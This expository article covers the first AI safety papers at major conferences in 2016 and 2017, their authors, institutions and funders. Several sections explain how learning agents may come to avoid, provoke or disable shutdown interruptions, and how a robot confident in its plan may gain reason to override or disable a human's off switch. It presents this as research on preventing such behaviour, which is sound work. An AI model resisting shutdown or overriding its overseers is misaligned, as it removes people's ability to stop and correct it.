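# Who wrote and who funded the first AI safety papers at major AI conferences, 2016–2017

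## The papers, the conferences and the kinds of funding

AI safety, as people worried about the long-term risks of AI use the term, is the study of how to keep very capable AI systems under human control and working toward what people want. Until about 2015, most of this work appeared in books, essays and small specialised meetings. In 2016 and 2017, a few papers motivated by these concerns passed peer review at general AI conferences. Their authors worked at a handful of institutions, some of which shared donors. So people ask who funded the papers and whether a well-known employer helped get them accepted.

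### Main track and workshop

Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences, while most other scientists use journals. Authors submit a finished paper by a deadline, several reviewers write assessments of it, and a senior reviewer weighs those and recommends acceptance or rejection. The accepted papers make up the conference's main track, and the organisers publish them in a volume called the proceedings. Conferences also host workshops, which are meetings of about a day on one subject. People who work on that subject organise the workshop and choose its papers, usually after a lighter review, and they tend to welcome unfinished work.

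Acceptance at a workshop therefore means that people who already cared about a subject found the paper interesting, while a main-track paper was accepted by reviewers who may not have cared about the subject.

Retellings often don't distinguish main-conference papers from workshop papers. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) describes six papers relevant to long-term safety and marks where each appeared at NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, the big machine learning conference, since renamed NeurIPS). Two were in the main conference and four were in workshops, three of them in a single workshop on reliable machine learning. Someone told only that NIPS had six safety papers that year could easily assume that all six were in the main conference.

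### The four papers

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked out how a person could repeatedly interrupt an agent that learns from rewards without the agent learning to avoid or seek the interruptions. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind. Armstrong listed two affiliations, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) mistakenly mentions "several others" as co-authors; the byline has only two names.

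*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, described a game between a human who knows what she wants and a robot that doesn't. Both are rewarded according to what she wants, so the robot has a reason to learn it and she has a reason to teach it. All four authors listed the University of California, Berkeley as their affiliation.

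The same four then wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which asks when a robot that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it working. By then Abbeel also listed OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute, a separate research institute in Berkeley, as affiliations. The four posted a preprint (a public copy put online before or during peer review) in 2016 and had a paper of the same title at a workshop of AAAI, another general AI conference, on 4 February 2017. The main-track version came out that August.

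In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. The paper lists Tom Brown under Google Brain, Google's in-house deep learning group, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI.

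| Paper | Conference | Place and dates | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | UAI 2016 (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) | New York, 25–29 June 2016 | Google DeepMind, FHI, MIRI |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | NIPS 2016 | Barcelona, 5–11 December 2016 | UC Berkeley |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | IJCAI 2017 (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) | Melbourne, 19–25 August 2017 | UC Berkeley, OpenAI, International Computer Science Institute |
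| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | NIPS 2017 | Long Beach, December 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain |

These four papers are a sensible set for tracing people and money because they cover the main institutions of the period and their authors link the work in print to long-term worries about AI. Three of them cite *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape human control. *The Off-Switch Game* doesn't cite it, but opens with a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing wondered whether people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power.

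The four papers in the table are a selection, and others could be included. The second main-conference paper on Krakovna's NIPS list was *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, by Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, an institution that isn't in the table. It gives an agent a way to explore unknown surroundings without getting into a situation it can't reverse. Krakovna also mentions a second safety paper from UAI that summer, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, on agents that learn to predict one another. It came out at the same conference as *Safely Interruptible Agents*, so neither can be called the first by date. *Safely Interruptible Agents* is the earliest of the four in the table by a little over five months. Whether it was the first overall depends on what counts as AI safety, and establishing that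 would require checking dates going back well before 2016.

### Why acceptance mattered

People who worried about long-term risk had mostly been talking to each other. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* made an early version of the argument that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself. It came out in 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a small meeting for people who already took human-level machines seriously. In 2015, two papers on machines that would accept being switched off or altered appeared at a workshop on AI and ethics. Armstrong wrote one alone and the other with three colleagues from MIRI's circle. Orseau and Armstrong cite both as earlier attempts on their problem, so this line of thought went from a workshop to a main conference track in about a year and a half.

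The main track gave AI safety papers a wider audience, including people who hadn't sought out the subject. Almost 6,000 people attended NIPS in 2016, according to Krakovna. Main-track papers also needed a different kind of argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the debate over whether a machine would resist being switched off had relied largely on informal reasoning, and they instead analyze the question as a game, with payoffs and theorems. For doctoral students, a main-track paper counts for much more than a workshop paper when universities and laboratories hire.

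The institutions also used the venue in their publicity. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced *Safely Interruptible Agents* on 1 June, more than three weeks before UAI opened, and named the conference in its second sentence. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) described UAI as one of the most prestigious conferences in machine learning. That is a little generous, since UAI is respected but far smaller than NIPS, and the institute was advertising its own paper. The World Economic Forum article, written for general readers, calls the paper "peer-reviewed" at first mention.

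Peer review didn't settle whether the underlying worry was justified, because reviewers assess theorems and experiments. A reviewer could admire the proofs in *Safely Interruptible Agents* and still think that superintelligent machines were a fantasy.

### The institutions

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company founded in 2010, for a reported £400 million in 2014. DeepMind appears as "Google DeepMind" in the 2016 byline and as "DeepMind" in the 2017 one. OpenAI was founded in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and remained one through 2017.

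Bostrom founded FHI, a research institute at the University of Oxford, in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley, a public university, in August 2016. MIRI is also in Berkeley, but it is a non-profit independent of the university. It was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The postal address in Armstrong's byline, "Berkeley, CA 94704", is MIRI's, not the university's.

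Two other organisations were involved as donors. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Krakovna co-founded in 2014, began giving grants for AI safety research in 2015. Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation that gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It took that name in 2014, was often called the Open Philanthropy Project, and has since been renamed Coefficient Giving.

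### Kinds of money

A project grant pays for a specific piece of research that the researcher describes and the funder approves, and it often has a number. For example, *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, lists the number of a Career Award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science. A centre grant pays to set up or run a whole institute, which then decides how to spend the money, so the donor may never have heard of a particular paper the grant helped fund.

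A named fellowship carries the donor's name and pays for one person, usually for some years. Armstrong was the Alexander Tamas Fellow in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, according to Pickles in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, an announcement on the university's website. Hadfield-Menell had an NSF Graduate Research Fellowship, which similarly supports a doctoral student, but with public money. Both kinds of fellowship are tied to the person, who may write several papers during the fellowship.

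Another kind of funding is the company budget, from which a laboratory pays its staff and buys its computers without applying for a grant. OpenAI was not an ordinary company in 2017, but it paid its researchers in the same way, so the term roughly fits both OpenAI and DeepMind. Company budgets were probably the largest kind of support for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and the hardest to put a figure on.

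Help in kind is support given as work or equipment instead of money. In AI it is usually computing time, but it can also be the work of paid labellers. Christiano and colleagues used contractors for most of the comparisons between clips. A footnote in the 2023 revision of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* estimates the cost of both computing and labelling for one Atari training run. A rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $700 a month and the run took about a day, so the computing comes to about $25. About five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would add about $36. These are estimates, not billed amounts. They also leave out the time of six researchers, which must have cost far more than the computing and labelling for that run combined.

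### What a funding statement can show

Authors usually thank their funders in the acknowledgments at the end of a paper. These funding statements are good evidence only of whom the authors chose to thank. They rarely give the amount, the date, or the part of the work the money paid for.

A funding acknowledgment shows only that the authors acknowledged some tie to the funder by the time the paper went to print. Suppose that two researchers at an institute end a paper by thanking the Ashdown Trust, an invented funder, for its support. The trust may have given the institute $3 million two years earlier, and six weeks of one author's salary may have come from that grant. It may have given the other author $1,200 for a flight to the conference. Or its first payment may have arrived after the conference had accepted the paper, while the authors were preparing the final copy. The acknowledgment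 would read the same in each case, and anyone counting "papers funded by the Ashdown Trust" would include the paper.

Some acknowledgments don't explain why a person is thanked. Orseau and Armstrong thank Alexander Tamas, along with many people at FHI, MIRI and DeepMind, without giving a reason. The paper doesn't mention any funding from Tamas. Armstrong's job title on Oxford's website shows that he was supported by a fellowship in Tamas's name, but Armstrong also worked on other things, so this doesn't establish that the fellowship funded the paper.

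A lack of grants in the acknowledgments is not reliable evidence about funding either. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* acknowledges no grants and thanks only draft readers, contractors, and OpenAI and DeepMind for "a supportive research environment". The employers paid for the work. For researchers like these, the listed affiliation is a better guide to funding than the acknowledgments, though it can also mislead, as Brown's does for anyone who skips the note underneath it.

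Other records can fill some of the gaps. The NSF's public database lists its awards by number, with amounts and dates, and large private donors often publish their grants. It is much harder to find out whose work a centre grant paid for, and in which months, because an institute has little reason to publish that and may sometimes not have kept track.

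## DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute on interruptible agents

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Orseau worked on the mathematics of idealised learning agents, while Armstrong had spent several years studying how to build a machine that would let people stop or alter it. Their institutions published several announcements about the paper, but none explains how the two met.

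People at FHI and DeepMind had known each other for a while. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of the institute by one of its researchers, includes a photograph of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis speaking at an FHI conference in January 2011, soon after he started the company. FHI hired Armstrong to work on technical AI safety that same year. Bostrom gave a talk at DeepMind in September 2014, which the University of Oxford lists as evidence in *AI*, its case study for the 2021 national assessment of research. Orseau may also have had his own connection to FHI. He published at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, part of the series where Omohundro had presented his argument about self-protecting machines. FHI hosted the next conference in Oxford in December 2012, and Orseau and Armstrong could have met there, but that is a guess.

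According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer AI practitioners who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety.

### The robot that stays indoors

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to maximize its total reward. Orseau and Armstrong begin with a warehouse robot that learns this way. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because that job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work then earns an average of 0.5 per job, less than sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though its designers chose the right rewards for the work.

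Half of the robot's trips really do come to nothing, so whether it is mistaken to expect this depends on whether the shutdowns are part of the job. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave a clearer example in its press release. Engineers training a Mars rover on Earth might switch it off and put it back at the start whenever it goes out of bounds. Nobody can do that on Mars, so a rover that has learned to expect it has learned something false about the place where it will work.

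The warehouse robot only avoids the place where people interrupt it, but a more capable agent might disable the button. If interruptions increased its reward, the agent would instead learn to provoke them.

Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data, an obvious remedy, is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if an operator stops a robot every time it is about to fall off a ledge and engineers delete those episodes, the remaining data will include only visits to ledges where nothing bad happened.

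### Interruptions as forced behaviour

In Orseau and Armstrong's model, an interruption leaves the agent's observations and rewards unchanged but temporarily replaces its rule for choosing actions. The learning algorithm processes those actions as if the agent had chosen them itself.

They write the idea as a formula. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action a after a history h of everything the agent has done and observed. The interruptible version of π is

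INT(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the agent should be interrupted after history h, for example because an operator has sent a signal. π_INT is the policy for an interrupted agent, which might be to stand still or step back from a cliff. The agent follows π_INT with probability θ·I(h) and its own policy otherwise.

The factor θ is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it. Orseau and Armstrong can't set θ to 1 from the start, because an agent that people always stopped at the same point might never find out what lies beyond it, and so might never learn the best way to act. Instead, they let θ rise toward 1 over time. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes ignore the button, most often early in training, when its behaviour is least reliable.

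Under their definition, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do no lasting damage to what it learns. In the long run, its own policy should do as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions, starting from whatever situation the interruptions have left it in. The stronger version of the definition requires the shortfall to shrink to zero, while the weaker one requires only the average shortfall over time to shrink to zero.

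A small example in the paper shows how an agent can fail this test by accounting for interruptions. The agent starts in a state where it can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to a second state for a reward of 1. Each step in the second state also gives 1, unless an interruption forces the agent to take an action that gives 0. Each future step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, moving is the best plan, with a total value of 2 against 1.8 for staying. If the agent obeys interruptions at least half the time, the value of moving falls below 1.75. An agent that accounts for interruptions therefore stays in the first state forever, where nobody has reason to interrupt it.

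Whether an ordinary learning algorithm makes this mistake depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After each step, they revise the value of the action just taken, using the reward plus the value of the next situation. For that second value, Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, even if the agent doesn't take it, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes.

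When the operator shuts down the warehouse robot outside, Q-learning still bases the value of going outside on carrying a box, the best action available there. Sarsa bases it on shutting down, so after enough rainy days the Sarsa robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa's update, which now uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the robot was forced to take. They call the result Safe Sarsa and prove that both it and Q-learning are safely interruptible in the strong sense.

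These proofs depend on strong assumptions. The number of situations must be finite, and the agent must be able to get from any one of them to any other. It can therefore never make a mistake that it can't undo, which rules out a robot that can fall down a stairwell.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore also look at a much more general agent. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2005. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, and no real computer could run it. AIXI doesn't explore enough to meet their definition, as Orseau had shown in 2013, so they use a related agent by Hutter and Tor Lattimore. This agent goes through a fixed list of possible worlds, acts as if the first one that fits its experience were true, and occasionally explores at random. The original version explores so rarely that θ would have to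 rise extremely slowly. By their formula, it would obey only about 62% of interruptions after a million steps. They make it explore more often, which raises the figure to about 93%, and prove that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense, provided the environment involves no chance.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" presents its proof as a counterexample to the worry, which it attributes to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown to protect its expected reward. The proof does show that great intelligence needn't lead to resistance. But the agent in it is purely theoretical, and its designers built the interruptions into it, so the result gives no reassurance about agents that weren't designed this way.

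Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether every learning algorithm can be repaired so easily, and they say that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. If people switch a robot off at two every morning, they will want it to finish what it is doing first, so it has to expect the interruption.

### Where the parts came from

Armstrong brought the problem to the collaboration. In *Utility Indifference*, his solo 2015 workshop paper, he proposed "compensatory rewards": when people interrupt the agent, it automatically receives a reward that makes up for whatever it lost. The warehouse robot would get enough reward for a trip interrupted because of rain that it had no reason to prefer sorting. This was meant to cancel the effect of a single interruption, while the 2016 paper deals with repeated ones. Sandberg lists a 2010 FHI technical report by Armstrong with the same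 title, so the idea was about six years old when Armstrong and Orseau published.

*Corrigibility*, the other 2015 workshop paper, applied the same idea to an agent's goals, trying to make the agent indifferent to whether people changed them. Armstrong wrote it with Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky. When MIRI announced the interruptibility paper, it explained that a corrigible agent helps its operators maintain, improve or replace it and doesn't resist them. Orseau and Armstrong tried to make an agent indifferent to whether people occasionally overrode its actions, which is a narrower aim and probably an easier one to prove theorems about.

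Orseau's earlier work is most visible in the general agent. The paper cites his 2013 result on AIXI and a 2011 result with Mark Ring on how an agent's shortcuts to reward can defeat any reward function. MIRI already knew his work, and its announcement recommends *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, by Orseau and Ring, and an earlier MIRI piece about Orseau's views on artificial general intelligence.

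These citations show whose earlier research each part of the paper drew on, but not who wrote which part, and nobody has published a division of the work. The contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa, which the main results depend on, was textbook material. Orseau would have known it well, but so might Armstrong by then.

MIRI appears in the byline only because of Armstrong, whom it called a research associate. That title could go to somebody with a job elsewhere, and FHI used it in the same way for Robin Hanson, an economics professor in the United States. The announcement doesn't mention a salary. MIRI and FHI were close that year. Ten people from MIRI flew to Oxford in May 2016 for a week-long workshop on controlling AI, and the two institutes then ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops together in Berkeley. Yet Oxford's announcements present the paper as the work of FHI and DeepMind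 and don't mention MIRI.

### Alexander Tamas

Alexander Tamas, the only person thanked by name in the paper, is a German technology investor. Primack (2013) reported in *Yuri Milner loses top dealmaker* that Tamas had worked at Goldman Sachs before joining Digital Sky Technologies, Milner's investment firm, in 2008. He was mainly responsible for the firm's international expansion, including investments in Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Alibaba. He left in January 2013 to start his own firm, Vy Capital.

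According to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Alexander Tamas*, he also founded a fellowship at FHI and a neuroscience research institute at Imperial College London. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) lists both Armstrong and Owain Evans, who ran FHI's internships in AI safety and machine learning, as research fellows of the Alexander Tamas Initiative, so Tamas's gift to FHI apparently supported at least two researchers.

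FHI doesn't seem to have published how much Tamas gave, but Sandberg's figures set a rough upper limit. He puts FHI's donations from private individuals before 2016 at £760,000, and separately mentions £225,000 that an unnamed private donor added to another programme. The Tamas initiative began before 2016, since Sandberg describes two centres that opened that year as following it. Even if both sums came entirely from Tamas, he would have given less than £1 million by the end of 2015. He may have given more afterwards.

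This money probably covered much of Armstrong's time on the paper. The fellowship was for work on AI and machine learning, and FHI called this paper its most notable work with DeepMind that year. Google, through DeepMind, paid Orseau. Nothing in these records suggests that Tamas chose the subject or had any connection with DeepMind.

### What the collaboration consisted of

FHI announced in June 2016 that Oxford academics were "teaming up with DeepMind". The evidence fits a paper written jointly by two researchers, with regular meetings added later, rather than an agreement between the institutions.

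In its annual review, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) describes weekly meetings with DeepMind researchers and monthly seminars that alternated between Oxford and London. The seminars seem to have started after the interruptible agents paper was finished, because the paper was public by 1 June 2016 and FHI reported hosting the second seminar between July and September. At that seminar, Orseau talked about his work on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the Berkeley paper, which had not yet been presented at a conference.

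The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was still describing the seminars as monthly in early 2017, but they may not have been quite that frequent. The annual review for 2016 lists the same two speakers and subjects for "the most recent seminar" as for the one from the summer. Either FHI reused an old paragraph or there had been no seminar since.

Jan Leike worked at both institutions. His paper with Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter won the best student paper award at the same UAI conference. FHI hired him in 2016, and he then left for DeepMind but remained a research associate at FHI, a title that suggests an unpaid position. He was at DeepMind when he helped write *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017.

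FHI also claimed "a series of internationally recognized papers" with DeepMind. The review names only two papers that someone from FHI wrote with someone it places at DeepMind, and Orseau was the DeepMind co-author of both. In 2016 the relationship depended on very few people.

Sandberg's history describes a formal partnership between FHI and the reinsurance firm Amlin, which paid the institute £900,000 between 2013 and 2016 to study risks that come from insurers relying on the same models. Sandberg believes this was the first industry collaboration by Oxford's philosophy department. He lists FHI's main funders in some detail, and DeepMind isn't among them. None of FHI's or Oxford's accounts mentions a contract with DeepMind either. There could have been a private one, for instance about confidentiality, but nothing in the public record implies one.

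Later descriptions made the tie sound more official. The 2021 case study calls the work a "joint Deepmind-FHI paper" and cites FHI's press release as documenting Google's intention to continue engaging with the institute. The press release contains a friendly remark from Orseau that there was no doubt FHI and DeepMind would work together again. He was a research scientist praising his co-author and couldn't commit Google to anything. The university wrote the case study to show assessors that its research had influenced the outside world, so it had an incentive to read the remark generously.

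### The big red button

Press coverage was more dramatic than Oxford's own accounts. On the university's website, Pickles described a method for interrupting agents safely and repeatedly, without mentioning a button or a rebelling machine. *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), published by the Oxford Martin School, which then included FHI, was slightly more dramatic. It quoted Armstrong's view that any agent naturally tends to avoid changes to its values.

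The World Economic Forum republished a Business Insider article whose headline was a question about what would happen if robots decided to take control. The article described the paper as a DeepMind study, done with Oxford scientists, to make sure that people could shut down self-learning machines. Its phrase "big red button" comes from the first lines of the paper's abstract, and Orseau and Armstrong themselves mention superintelligence.

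The article is also fairer than its headline. Orseau explained to the reporter by email that the method lets a supervisor take control and makes the agent "believe" it has chosen to shut down, and the reporter included the caveat that some algorithms might not be easy to adapt. Orseau and Armstrong had proved what certain agents learn in the long run, if their designers install the interruptions beforehand and accept that the agent will sometimes ignore them, but a reader could finish the article thinking that DeepMind had built an off switch.

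MIRI (2016) called the coverage "often hyperbolic" in its June newsletter and linked to seven outlets, including BBC News and Newsweek. FHI counted the coverage as a success. In its annual review, it claimed more than a hundred articles and added that Hassabis and Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, had pinned tweets about the paper to the top of their profiles. The tweets are some of the better evidence that DeepMind's leaders, and not just Orseau, cared about this work.

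### After the paper

Armstrong and Orseau started on a sequel almost at once. According to FHI's summer 2016 update, it would cover agents that can't explore fully because of the interruptions, which is the problem θ was meant to work around, and cases where the operator wants to punish bad behaviour. Armstrong was still extending the work on interruptibility in early 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) no longer mentioned the subject in its summary of his work, but he was writing a paper on value learning with Leike and working with others at DeepMind. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, was also collaborating with DeepMind on AI safety.

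FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which by then oversaw the institute, had barred it from raising money or hiring since 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. This is the institute's side, and the faculty may well see it differently. His account doesn't connect the closure to DeepMind or to the work on AI safety. The page that replaced FHI's website lists *Safely Interruptible Agents* among the institute's key papers.

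## The Berkeley authors and the Open Philanthropy grant

The two Berkeley papers have the same four authors, who all worked in one department. The best known was Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which over 1,500 universities have used, according to *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a profile by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, the method that the first paper starts from. A program that uses this method watches somebody's behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it.

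Pieter Abbeel, an associate professor, had used inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng in 2004 to train machines from human demonstrations. Anca Dragan, an assistant professor, had studied how a robot should move so that a person watching can tell what it is about to do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student and the first author of both papers. So one or another of the four had already published on most of what the first paper combines, and Open Philanthropy's August 2016 grant can't have funded that earlier work.

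### Learning what a person wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, begins with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Russell's textbook gives an example of getting this wrong. If a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, its best plan is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

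A robot could instead learn the right rewards by watching people, but "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two problems with this. The first is that a robot that watches somebody make coffee in the morning could end up wanting coffee itself. That is easy to fix by having the robot always pursue the person's reward and use what it sees only to find out what that reward is. The harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as an expert who does the task alone, as efficiently as possible. Somebody who makes coffee that way is a bad teacher, because she never stops to show where the spare coffee is and the robot has no chance to ask what a button is for.

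The authors therefore describe the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the human learns a parameter θ that describes her preferences, while the robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. At every step both see the state of the world, s, and both act, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is her action and a_R is the robot's. The best solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the game has no separate rules requiring them to.

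In the paper's example, a human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she likes staples very slightly more, with θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert working alone would make two staples. If she does, a robot that takes her for such an expert learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

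In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, her total from one of each, 1 + 50, equals her total from staples, 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ). The authors conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even when those aren't the best way to do the job.

Finding the best pair of strategies is normally a very hard computation when two players know different things. In this game, the human has only one secret, θ, and it never changes. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that the game is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker who can't see θ, and that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its current beliefs about θ. This makes the computation exponentially easier, though still difficult. The proof assumes that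 somebody could program both players with a joint strategy beforehand, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

They also ran a simulation in which a program played the human. The program steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time while the robot watched, and then the robot steered itself from a random starting place. In one version, the program went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. In the other, it chose a route that would teach the robot more, such as one that visited two good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the teaching route did better on all three measures. This was a small test of a narrow claim, and it is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

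### Leaving the off switch alone

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same human has a button that turns the robot off, and the robot can disable the button. The robot has a plan that is worth U to her, where U may be negative. Only she knows U. The robot can carry out the plan at once, which gives U, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also tell her the plan and wait while she decides whether to press the button.

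Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a woman and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, she lets the good plan go ahead and stops the bad one, which is worth 6 on average. The robot's only aim is to benefit her, so it waits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the advantage of waiting Δ and prove that, if the human chooses rationally,

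Δ = min{E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0)}

In the example the two terms are 6 and 4, so Δ, the difference between waiting and acting at once, is 4. Neither term can be negative, so a robot facing a rational human never has a reason to disable the switch. If it thinks the plan could be either good or bad, it has a positive reason to keep the switch working. This logic is familiar in economics, where a sensible decision-maker never loses by getting free information. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero.

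The argument fails if she presses the button without regard to U, as lightning might. Waiting then only adds a chance of losing a plan worth 2 on average. If she does consider U but sometimes chooses wrongly, waiting is still worthwhile in the example as long as she does so less than 40% of the time. But a robot certain that its plan is worth 10 loses something by waiting if there is any chance that she will press the button by mistake. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler the off switch.

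When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the plan gets better for her. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her choices follow her interests. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

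A robot that knows nothing about what she wants can't choose a useful plan, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. In the authors' calculations, the robot is most valuable to her when its uncertainty is accurate. Making it more uncertain than that gives it a stronger reason to wait but makes it less valuable, and the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from. They infer that human oversight will get harder to arrange as AI systems make more complicated decisions.

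Δ also shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain about what the human wants. A robot that keeps learning about her therefore has less and less reason to defer, and if she sometimes makes mistakes, it may end up with a reason to override her. "The Off-Switch Game" presents this as a balance that designers must strike, and leaves for later work whether a robot would try to manipulate her choices.

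The Berkeley authors compare their work with two earlier approaches. In *Corrigibility*, Armstrong and his MIRI co-authors could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and turning itself off. Orseau and Armstrong asked whether interruptions spoil what an agent learns, while the Berkeley authors ask whether an agent's best behaviour includes letting somebody switch it off. They call their results complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's.

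### The grant

Berkeley launched CHAI, with Russell as director, on 29 August 2016 (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. The co-investigators and collaborators were Abbeel, Dragan and Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and cognitive science, at Berkeley; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Three of the four Berkeley authors thus helped to lead the centre, and the fourth was a student in the same department.

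Open Philanthropy wanted to build AI safety as a field. It expected the centre to make it much easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps take it up as a career, and it thought that those who already cared about it might be able to spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Russell's statements suited that last aim. *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from TerraSwarm, another research programme that Abbeel belonged to, quotes Russell as wanting "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions".

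The general evidence for this strategy was thin. Open Philanthropy's unfinished study of how philanthropists had built other fields gave it the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres, but unsuccessful efforts may have included them just as often. The case for Russell himself was stronger. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks it worried about, and it thought that he communicated well and had a good reputation. This account is Open Philanthropy's own, though Berkeley staff reviewed it before publication.

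The grant was large by the standards of Russell's other funding, but less than he thought a centre could use. Spread evenly, it came to about $1.1 million a year. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later around $7 million a year.

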